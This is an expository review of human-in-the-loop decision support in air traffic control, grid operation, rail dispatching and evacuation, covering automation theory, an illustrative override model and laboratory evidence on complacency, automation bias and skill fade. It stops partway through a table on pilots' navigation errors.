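# Human-in-the-loop decision support for critical infrastructure operators: where human judgement helps and where it adds risk

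## What infrastructure operators decide, and what decision support does for them

Power grids, railways, airspace and disaster response depend on people who make decisions in real time. Most of them work in control rooms, and nearly all have software at hand. An operator is anyone with the authority to act on such a system as events unfold, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller, a grid operator, a train dispatcher or an emergency manager. Decision support is software that gathers information, interprets it or recommends what to do, but leaves the decision to the operator. Engineers say there is a human in the loop when nothing happens until a person approves or acts.

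Operators have long used decision-support software, but it now does more of the analysis. Controllers at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, supervise up to 5,500 flights a day. TU Delft reports that until March 2024 their software could flag a possible conflict between two aircraft but left them to work out the solution. Its successor shows them which manoeuvres are safe. The usual reason for keeping a person in such decisions is to catch the software's mistakes, but a person can also add mistakes by approving bad advice, rejecting good advice, or taking too long over either.

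### Four decisions

An en-route air traffic controller guides aircraft through a block of airspace called a sector and keeps them at least a fixed distance apart. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.8005 Operation of air traffic control service* sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to flight level 410 (about 41,000 feet) and 2,000 feet above it. The usual horizontal radar minimum in en-route airspace is 5 nautical miles. If two airliners at the same level are due to pass within 3 nautical miles of each other in six minutes, the controller can turn one of them, change its speed or move it to another level. Each option uses extra fuel or time and may create a new conflict with a third aircraft. Two jets flying towards each other at 450 knots close 15 nautical miles every minute, so even a short delay leaves the controller much less room to separate them.

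A grid operator's typical problem is how to prevent an overload. A transmission line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and protective equipment disconnects it. Its power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. To keep one failure from spreading, grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator.

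*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule with a synthetic grid in which three parallel lines join two substations. One line is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their thermal limit. An operator can work out mentally that if either trips, the other will carry about 140% of its limit, an overload of 40%. A full simulation puts the overload at 34.8%. The operator therefore has to intervene while both lines are still within their limits. North American rules require a check of this kind every 30 minutes. Most utilities run it every five minutes, and a single run for a territory as large as the western grid can simulate more than 9,000 possible failures.

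Operators take remedial actions roughly in order of cost, starting with free ones such as switching a line or adjusting voltage equipment. Next they pay some power stations to produce more and others less, which engineers call redispatch. Lindner (2026), in a dissertation on the German grid, describes this as a costly, routine way to keep the system N-1 secure. In Texas, the main grid operator, ERCOT (2026), instructs staff in its operating manual to issue an Emergency Notice if ordinary measures fail and the transmission system is in an unreliable state. The last resort is to disconnect customers. Anderson and colleagues recount that after a windstorm brought down dozens of lines in Ohio in June 2022, operators simulated the grid with five elements out and called for disconnecting 500 megawatts of demand to prevent a cascade.

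A train dispatcher's typical problem is a breakdown on a busy line. The dispatcher can hold the trains behind it, reroute them or give them different platforms. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, point out that such a local change on a dense network can cause delays across the whole system and hours into the future. The dispatcher may have minutes to decide after an accident or a technical failure, but a few hours to arrange a detour around a temporary obstruction. Because signalling prevents most collisions whatever the dispatcher chooses, the decision often affects which trains run late rather than whether they collide.

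When a hurricane or wildfire approaches, an emergency manager must decide whether people should leave, which people, and when. In many places an elected official signs the order and the manager advises. Evacuation takes hours because residents must hear the order, pack and get through traffic. An early order relies on a forecast that may prove wrong, and evacuations cost money and sometimes lead to deaths, but waiting too long can leave people in their cars when the danger arrives.

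Mussi and colleagues compared the grid, rail and air traffic cases in a workshop with the companies that run these networks, and found that the decisions had much the same structure. In each case, capacity is limited, there are many possible actions, forecasts are uncertain, aims conflict, several parties have to coordinate, and time is short. They did not include evacuation, but it fits the description, with road space as the limited capacity. The jobs differ more in how far a decision can be undone. An air traffic controller can reverse a turn within a minute or two, but nobody can reverse an evacuation once the roads have filled.

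### The last time to decide

A deadline for an effect is not the deadline for the decision. Mussi and colleagues define the last time to decide as the latest moment at which an action can begin and still work in time:

last time to decide = deadline for the effect − lead time of the action

Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself at 14:20 unless the overload is cleared, and the remedy takes 12 minutes to work. The operator must decide by 14:08. If the alarm sounds at 14:00, that leaves eight minutes to decide.

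In those eight minutes, a grid operator has to complete the sequence that Anderson and colleagues describe: identify the cause, think of a remedy, test it against the current state of the grid, test it again against other possible failures, and submit it to the regional coordinator for approval. If testing each remedy takes three minutes, the operator can test two and has two minutes left for the other steps.

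Each action also has its own decision deadline. The operator would have had to start a generator that needs 30 minutes by 13:50, before the alarm, but can leave a two-minute switching operation until 14:18. Waiting can help because the forecast improves and the problem may disappear, but it also rules out the slower remedies one by one. Evacuation involves the same trade-off on a larger scale. If an area takes 24 hours to clear and dangerous winds will arrive at 18:00 on Friday, officials must order the evacuation by 18:00 on Thursday, when the storm's track may still be uncertain.

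### In, on and out of the loop

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish three arrangements by what the system may do without a person. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until someone approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can interrupt or take over. With the human out of the loop, it runs without routine intervention, within limits its designers set. They also describe a human in command, who sets the goals and limits within which the system works.

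If the operator is in the loop and has not decided by 14:08, the software waits for approval, and the line disconnects at 14:20 if none comes. If the operator is on the loop, the software starts the remedy at 14:08 unless the operator has stopped it. A slow or distracted operator in the loop can therefore hold up a remedy that is needed, while one on the loop can let a bad remedy go ahead.

Sharma and Pursiainen would leave the millisecond balancing of electricity to machines, because people are physically too slow for it. They put a human in the loop for restoring service after a failure, and a human in command for crises. This allocation is reasoned from the nature of the tasks, with no trial behind it. It also leaves a practical difficulty open, since a rule that a person must approve an action does not give that person the time or the information to judge it. (The European Union's AI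 Act uses the broader term human oversight and does not prohibit fully automated operation.)

### Four stages of automation

Terms such as "human-in-the-loop" describe who has the final say, but not how much work the software has already done. To describe that work, researchers still use a scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level, from low to high, so a system has four separate levels rather than one overall score. "Degree of automation" is a looser term for how much of the sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting the machine does. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing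 it.

An older ten-step scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank divides the choosing and acting stages more finely. At step 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at step 3 a short list, and at step 4 a single suggestion. At step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At step 6 it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. The change from in the loop to on the loop comes between steps 5 and 6.

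Decision-support tools already in use help operators in different ways. Air traffic controllers at Maastricht have a new display called the Lateral Obstacle & Resolution Display, or LORD. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) explains the idea behind it. The screen marks which combinations of heading and speed are safe for an aircraft and which would lead to a conflict, and the controller picks any point in the safe region. For grids and railways, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, which it calls the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room, and the Rail Control System of the Swiss Federal Railways. In the United States, emergency managers on hurricane coasts use HURREVAC, a program that combines the official storm forecast with estimates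 of how long each area takes to evacuate.

| Work | Tool | Furthest stage the software reaches | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | LORD | Choosing, at a low level: it shows safe and unsafe manoeuvres | Selecting a manoeuvre and instructing the pilot |
| Grid operation | GridOptions | Choosing: it offers several remedial actions with evidence for and against each | Selecting one, or none |
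| Train dispatching | Rail Control System | Choosing: it provides routing options as traffic changes | Selecting among the options |
| Emergency management | HURREVAC | Analysing: it estimates when an evacuation would have to start | Whether to evacuate, whom and when |

All four have a human in the loop, since a person makes the choice, but that person's work varies a great deal. The emergency manager has to form a plan, whereas the grid operator can start from plans the software has already worked out.

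### Forecasts, alarms, optimisers and assistants

Another way to sort the tools is by what reaches the operator, because each kind of output needs a different kind of check.

A forecast describes a likely future without recommending an action. Its main design choice is how far ahead to look. SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* lists three layers in air traffic control: conflict alerts that look one or two minutes ahead, a tactical tool that looks five to eight minutes ahead, and a planning tool that looks up to 20 or 30 minutes ahead. In April 2026, according to Travel Tomorrow, US transportation secretary Sean Duffy said that software under development would let controllers resolve a conflict an hour and a half or two hours beforehand, instead of seeing it 15 minutes ahead. Looking further ahead leaves more actions available, but more can change in two hours than in 15 minutes, so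 some of the predicted conflicts would not have happened even if controllers had done nothing.

An alarm goes off when a measurement or forecast crosses a threshold. In the grid tool that Anderson and colleagues describe, a possible failure counts as "potentially harmful" if it would load equipment to 95% of its rating and "harmful" above 100%. A lower threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. The operator has to decide whether each alarm is false, which takes some knowledge of where the software is weak. According to SKYbrary, for instance, tactical tools based only on surveillance data are unreliable for climbing or descending aircraft whose ground speed may change by more than 100 knots. The grid simulation compares the grid before and after a failure and assumes that the transition between the two states is stable, so it can miss instability during the transition.

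Optimisers search a large set of actions for the one that scores best on a stated objective. They then issue an advisory, which recommends a specific action, such as turning an aircraft 10 degrees to the right. An advisory is harder to check than an alarm, because the operator has to ask whether the action is safe, whether a better one exists, and whether the objective left out something that matters today. Zou and colleagues write that controllers have accepted few such algorithms into daily use. Some are opaque, some miss operational constraints, and some do not match the way controllers work. Grid operators also work differently from optimisers. According to Anderson and colleagues, they think of one remedy from experience, test it, and move to another only if it fails, while an optimiser compares many at once. GridOptions partly addresses this difficulty by offering several options with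 their evidence. Operators can also rely too heavily on automation. They may follow wrong advice despite signs that it is wrong (automation bias), or take over badly after the machine has done the work for a long time (the out-of-the-loop problem).

The newest type of decision support is the assistant built on a large language model, which answers free-form questions in text. Such an assistant could search a procedure manual, summarise the previous shift's log or explain an optimiser's reasons in words. It can therefore act as a forecast, an alarm or an advisory depending on the question, and its wrong answers can read as smoothly as its right ones. An alarm has a threshold and, with enough use, a known rate of false alarms, but an operator has no comparable figure for a paragraph of text. Checking the text may require the same manual lookup that the assistant was meant to replace.

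### Why the kind of evidence matters

It is hard to tell from any single body of evidence whether a person improves these decisions, because each selects cases differently. Accident reports, for example, are written about failures. Operators might overrule an advisory 1,000 times, with 990 of these decisions preventing harm or doing none and ten ending in accidents. Someone who read only the ten inquiry reports would see only harmful decisions and might conclude that operators should stop overruling software.

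Records of routine work have the opposite bias. Nearly every shift ends well, including shifts where the operator's judgement was poor but was never tested, and a successful rescue may leave only a line in a log. Even this material is scarce for grid control rooms, where Anderson and colleagues found few citable sources on how operators use their tools.

An experimenter can make the software fail a known number of times and withhold it from half the participants, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the person. But the job is simpler than in a real control room. Participants know that nobody will die, they often expect something to go wrong within the hour, and they seldom have to telephone a neighbouring control room while they think. Simulator trials with professionals restore some of the missing work, and tests in working control rooms restore more,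 but with fewer failures to observe. Pooling all these results would mix the effects of how the cases were selected with the operators' ability. It makes more sense to begin with theory, to identify what to count, and then go from the most controlled settings to the least.

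## Theory: when a human check should improve a decision

A human check improves decisions if it removes more errors than it adds. That depends on how well the operator can judge the software's advice and how often the advice is wrong. Most of the classic theory deals with the operator's ability.

### Fitts's list

The best-known attempt to divide work between people and machines comes from air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on the research that a future control system would need. The ten psychologists compared people with the machines of their day:

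| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
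| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

An engineer who takes the list literally gives each function to the person or the software, whichever does it better, so the software calculates and the person judges. A tool like GridOptions divides the work roughly this way. But in the same chapter, Fitts and colleagues wrote that people make poor monitors because they become bored and inattentive when they have little to do. They added that nobody can make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand.

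Fitts and colleagues wanted machines to monitor people instead of the other way round. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already left most collision prevention to automatic machines. Fitts and colleagues still treated the idea that people monitor poorly as a hypothesis, and suggested testing it in power plants and at military lookout posts. They had less evidence for another idea, that people may cope with overload better than machines do. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, and informed people believed that human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through.

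Parts of the Fitts list are out of date. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, note that computers had by then overtaken people at chess and, in some circumstances, at recognising faces, and that machine learning had given them a form of inductive reasoning. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that the effort had been "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough description of how engineers automate the functions that machines perform better than people. But comparing how well people and machines perform alone cannot settle whether a person should check a machine, because a weaker judge can still improve the result by catching mistakes that the stronger one misses.

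### Bainbridge's ironies

The operator's abilities may also change once a machine has taken over much of the work. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation*, mainly about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people might expect.

Bainbridge began with designers who consider the operator unreliable and want to remove them from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. These tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

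Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also gain this knowledge largely by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on staff who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would lack that background. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

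The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once has to act on minimal information. The grid operator in the earlier example would have eight minutes between the alarm and the deadline for a decision, about half of Bainbridge's 15 minutes.

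Monitoring may look easier, but Bainbridge thought that people could not do it reliably either. Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour and remain effective. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. (The half-hour limit concerns displays where almost nothing happens, so it does not apply directly to a controller handling a busy sector.)

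The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that an organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge called this check an "impossible task". If designers can fully specify the rules for a decision, the computer can apply them faster, and to more factors, than a person can follow in real time, so the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But if the organisation brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a doubtful standard for accepting its results.

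Bainbridge's argument goes too far for some decisions, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A grid operator can simulate a recommended switching action without knowing how the optimiser found it. The simulation tests whether the action clears the overload, but not whether a cheaper remedy exists. The argument is stronger where the operator has no independent test, or no time to run one.

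Bainbridge argued that if operators must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and speeds they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a fault can hide it until the trend is beyond control. Operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training also has to teach general strategies. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to intervene.

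Bainbridge supported this argument with earlier studies rather than her own experiment. In one example, which A. R. Ephrath presented at a 1980 symposium, performance fell when operators had a computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her idea to the discipline that tries to solve such problems, specifically to its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

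### Dekker and Woods: automation changes the work

Bainbridge asked what work remains for people after a system is automated. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to dividing the work between people and machines at all. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a common nickname for lists like Fitts's. They argue that such lists assume a machine can take over a task while the rest of the job stays the same. In practice, they write, automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

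Suppose software takes over the search for conflicts in an air traffic sector because machines are better at repetitive tasks. Controllers used to keep track of the traffic partly by doing that search. Without it, they have more time to plan ahead but may know less about the surrounding aircraft when an advisory appears. Comparing how well people and machines find conflicts would not reveal either effect.

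De Winter and Dodou reply that engineers cannot use theories of cooperation to decide whether to automate a particular function, and that these theories are hard to falsify. The complaint is fair, since engineers do have to assign functions somehow. De Winter and Dodou also point out that Fitts and colleagues foresaw some of the problem, including pilots who lose manual skill by relying on the autopilot. But Dekker and Woods's objection still affects how to evaluate a human check, because a test of controllers working without the software cannot establish how well they will spot its mistakes after using it for five years.

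### When to trust an operator's intuition

Operators short of time often have to judge advice by intuition. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when such judgements deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked, including fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions.

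Skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The first is a regular environment, where cues have a stable relationship to what happens next. The second is an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback. Confidence does not show that either condition has been met, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition that is not based on skill.

Routine air traffic meets both conditions fairly well. Aircraft fly within known physical limits and follow standard procedures, and a controller handles many of them in a shift and soon sees whether a turn has worked. But a controller who separates two aircraft early never finds out whether they would have passed safely anyway, so controllers learn more about which interventions work than about which were unnecessary. Kahneman and Klein also write that algorithms outperform people in highly predictable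 environments, where people sometimes fail because their attention lapses. A controller's intuition about routine traffic may therefore be trustworthy and still be less reliable than software.

Large blackouts are different. Power flows obey physical laws, so the environment is regular and offers useful cues, but operators get little practice and may never experience a large blackout. Experience of single overloads may not prepare an operator for a cascade with five lines out. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Simulator training can provide practice and quick feedback, but only for failures that the trainers have thought of.

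The operator also has to recognise when a situation has become unfamiliar. Klein emphasises that real experts often notice an anomaly and start to reason deliberately, while Kahneman puts more weight on professionals who stay confident when they move from tasks they have mastered to tasks they have not. If operators in a blackout are more like the professionals Kahneman describes, an operator's confidence in an override is no reason to trust it more.

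Evacuation decisions provide the poorest feedback. An emergency manager may deal with only a few in a career, and their outcomes can be misleading. If the storm turns away, an evacuation order looks like a mistake and waiting looks wise, even if ordering was the best choice given the forecast. Kahneman and Klein warn that people whose judgements succeed by chance are prone to an illusion of skill. The manager may still know how quickly a particular road floods or how long a care home takes to empty, so it would make sense to trust their intuition more on such local matters than on the storm's track.

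Software may also perform poorly where conditions are poor for intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, in which algorithms were more accurate than people in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8. They attribute much of the advantage to algorithms using weak cues the same way every time. But a useful algorithm, they add, needs a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome and conditions that are unlikely to change. Rare blackouts and evacuations give both operators and statistical models few past cases to learn from.

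### A simple model of overrides

A simple model shows how the operator's ability combines with the software's error rate. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Assume that every advisory is either right or wrong, and that without a human check the system carries out all of them. Four probabilities then describe the arrangement:

- e: the advice is wrong
- d: the operator spots wrong advice and overrides it
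- f: the operator overrides right advice
- r: the operator acts acceptably after an override

Without the check, the error rate is e. With the check, it is:

error rate = e·(1 − d) + e·d·(1 − r) + (1 − e)·f·(1 − r)

The first term counts wrong advice that the operator misses. The second counts wrong advice that the operator spots but replaces with another bad action, and the third counts right advice that the operator replaces with a bad action. Comparing this total with e shows that the check helps only if:

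e·d·r > (1 − e)·f·(1 − r)

The left side is the rate at which the operator fixes wrong advice, and the right side is the rate at which the operator spoils correct advice. Suppose the operator spots 60% of wrong advice (d = 0.6), overrides 5% of correct advice (f = 0.05) and acts acceptably after 80% of overrides (r = 0.8). The table applies these figures to 10,000 advisories from two versions of the software.

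| Per 10,000 advisories | Software wrong 5% of the time | Software wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions without the check | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong advice that the operator misses | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong advice that the operator spots but replaces badly | 60 | 6 |
| Right advice that the operator replaces badly | 95 | 99.5 |
| Bad decisions with the check | 355 | 125.5 |

The same operator reduces the error rate from 5% to 3.55% with the first version of the software, but raises it from 0.5% to about 1.26% with the second. The second version makes fewer mistakes, so the operator corrects 24 instead of 240, but has slightly more chances to turn correct advice into a wrong decision. For this operator, the check stops helping once the software is wrong less than about 2% of the time.

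Put more simply, the check helps only if the share of overrides that reject wrong advice is greater than 1 − r, the operator's chance of acting badly after an override, which is 20% here. With the first version of the software, about 39% of overrides reject wrong advice, so overriding improves decisions on average. With the second, only about 6% do, so overriding makes decisions worse on average.

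In this example, giving the operator time and tools to test the replacement action helps more than telling them to be more suspicious. Even an operator who spotted every mistake by the better software would leave an error rate of about 1.1%, more than twice that of the software alone. If the operator still spotted 60% of mistakes but acted acceptably after 95% of overrides, the rate would fall to about 0.46%, slightly below the software's.

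The model counts all errors equally, but operators cannot. Following wrong advice might cause a blackout, while wrongly overriding right advice might cause only an expensive redispatch. With the better software, the check would still reduce total harm if following wrong advice did just over four times as much damage, on average, as replacing right advice with a wrong decision. This assumes that replacing wrong advice with another wrong decision does as much damage as following it. A check that increases the number of errors can therefore be worth having if it prevents the worst ones.

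Using a single value for d also obscures mistakes that neither the software nor the operator can detect. If a faulty sensor feeds both the software and the operator's screen, wrong advice may look right to the operator. Suppose that half of the first version's mistakes come from such faults and that the operator can never spot those mistakes. The overall value of d then falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the check reduces the error rate only from 5% to 4.75%. A second person looking at the same screen would not help in those cases, but an independent measurement might.

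The value of d also changes when the software improves. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring automation effectively after it had worked well for a long time, and later laboratory experiments measured this kind of over-reliance. If d fell to 0.3 with the better software, and nothing else changed, the error rate would rise to about 1.38%. But an operator who trusts the software more may also override correct advice less often, which lowers f. In the extreme case where the operator approves everything, d and f are both zero and the check has no effect on the error rate. The check still takes time, which the model also leaves out, and even a correct approval may be useless if it arrives after the deadline for the decision.

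### The base-rate problem for alarms

Operators face similar arithmetic when software raises an alarm instead of giving advice. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is a real event. The alarm detects 95% of real events and goes off falsely in 2% of the other cases. In 100,000 cases there are 100 real events, and the alarm detects 95 of them. Among the other 99,900 cases it goes off 1,998 times. The share of alarms that are real is:

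95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

About 21 of every 22 alarms are false, even though the alarm is right in about 98% of all cases. This is because the base rate, or how often real events occur regardless of the alarm, is low. People often ignore base rates. Kahneman and Klein recount that the psychologist Paul Meehl thought clinicians made inferior predictions partly because they consistently neglected them.

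An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right about 95% of the time but would ignore all 95 real events the alarm had detected. The alarm is still useful because it raises the chance of a real event from 0.1% to 4.5%. A 4.5% chance may justify checking another instrument, but it would seldom justify disconnecting customers immediately. An emergency manager might reasonably act on the same chance if waiting could lead to many deaths.

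Even if the alarm caught every event, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to about 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to about 32%, although doing this by raising the threshold usually makes the alarm miss more real events. Adding a second alarm can help more. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first alarm's, about 69% of the cases in which both go off are real. But if both alarms depend on the same sensor, a single fault can set them both off, so the operator learns much less from their agreement.

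## Laboratory experiments on monitoring, over-reliance and lost skill

The model of overrides treated the operator's chance of spotting wrong advice as fixed. In laboratory experiments, that chance varies with how the software has behaved, what else the operator has to do and how much of the work the software has taken over.

### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The share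 of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently with either kind of routine.

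This result narrows Bainbridge's claim that people cannot monitor well. The participants could monitor well, but did so badly once they had other tasks to attend to and the routine's behaviour stopped changing. Both conditions are usually present in control rooms. For example, a train dispatcher on the telephone about a broken-down train is not watching the rest of the line.

Even someone who divided their attention ideally would miss some failures, because each look at a gauge that the software already monitors takes time from work that only the person can do. Missed failures therefore do not prove that someone checked too rarely. To show complacency in the strict sense, an experimenter has to work out how often a person ought to check and then record how often they do.

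### Automation bias

People using a decision aid can make two kinds of error. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not announce it, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both.

Eighty undergraduates kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while responding to events on a map and four gauges. There were 100 events over about 67 minutes. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

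Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. All but one of them followed at least one wrong instruction.

The aid still improved the students' total score. The table splits the total by type of event. Some entries were calculated by subtraction from Skitka's averages.

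| Average correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 | +11.18 |
| 6 events it failed to announce | 5.82 | 3.56 | −2.26 |
| 6 events on which it gave wrong instructions | about 6 | 2.08 | about −3.92 |
| All 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 | +4.99 |

So the aid prevented about 11 errors and caused about six. If the errors it caused were on average more than 1.8 times as harmful as those it prevented, the students would have been better off without it.

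On the same figures, the aid alone would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. The students corrected an average of 5.64 of its 12 failures but got 4.97 of the other 88 events wrong, so their net improvement on the aid was less than one event. Someone who had checked every gauge and the map could have handled all 100 correctly.

The students failed to check the aid at the right moments even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Errors were more common among students who believed that following the aid made their responses more accurate or let them "off-load" responsibility.

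Experience does not remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights where both kinds of error were possible, and the pilots made such errors too. When they later described their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that would have supported the automated warning but had not been there. An investigator who asks an operator why they followed bad advice may therefore hear about evidence that never existed. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and attributed much of these problems to how people allocate attention.

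### Taking over when the machine fails

After noticing a failure, a person has to take over the work. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then made the system fail. Participants with less situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening and what will follow, then took longer to decide. Awareness was higher when participants had kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because people shifted from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. Participants can hardly have lost much skill during a laboratory experiment, so an operator may take over badly even with their skills intact.

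Some experiments compare several degrees of automation to find out how much the machine should do. Kaber and Endsley (1997) compared ten in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. There were too many to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. The level of automation determined who devised options, who chose one and who carried it out (the student, the computer or both). Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation shut off three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen to ask the student what was going on.

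In normal operation, students dealt with the most boxes when they formed the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer devised options together. Who then chose among the options made no significant difference. Kaber and Endsley suggested that having to generate options may have overloaded the students. Another possible reason is that they lost time reading the computer's suggestions while the boxes kept moving. Either explanation would matter for a tool that offers a grid operator a list of remedies, although an operator with eight minutes has more time to read than these students had.

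Fewer boxes were missed as automation increased, and the most were missed under fully manual control. The most useful help in normal operation was having the computer carry out the actions. But in the fuller journal account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber report that students who had been given this help recovered worse from failures.

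Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* and found a similar trade-off. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better and had a lower workload while the machine worked, but they performed worse and had poorer situation awareness when it failed. These losses were most likely where automation went beyond analysing information to selecting an action.

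A plausible reason for a boundary at that point is that an emergency manager using HURREVAC has to understand the situation to form a plan, while a grid operator using GridOptions can approve a finished plan without understanding the situation. Seeing the evidence for several options may preserve some of the operator's understanding, but the pooled experiments do not establish how much.

A high degree of automation may still be the right choice despite the meta-analysis's findings. If the software fails once in 10,000 decisions, a small gain on the other 9,999 may outweigh a large loss on that one, though perhaps not if that failure could black out a region. The choice depends on how often the particular system fails and how much harm its failures cause, and the 18 laboratory and simulator experiments cannot provide either figure.

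### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected manual skill to decline in operators who only monitor. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flight time, most of it in highly automated aircraft. Each flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away) with different automatic systems switched off.

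The pilots' manual flying skills had mostly survived. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (the display that shows a pilot how to move the controls) turned off. Yet with both off, the pilots left their assigned course on just one of 48 occasions during the arrival. They had more trouble holding speeds, especially in the missed approach, where in one condition they missed 38% of the assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

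The pilots did worse on thinking tasks. They had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and guides it to each point on the route in turn. All had learned to do this, but none still practised it.

| Navigation task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
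| Stay above the minimum altitude on approach | 3 of 16 |
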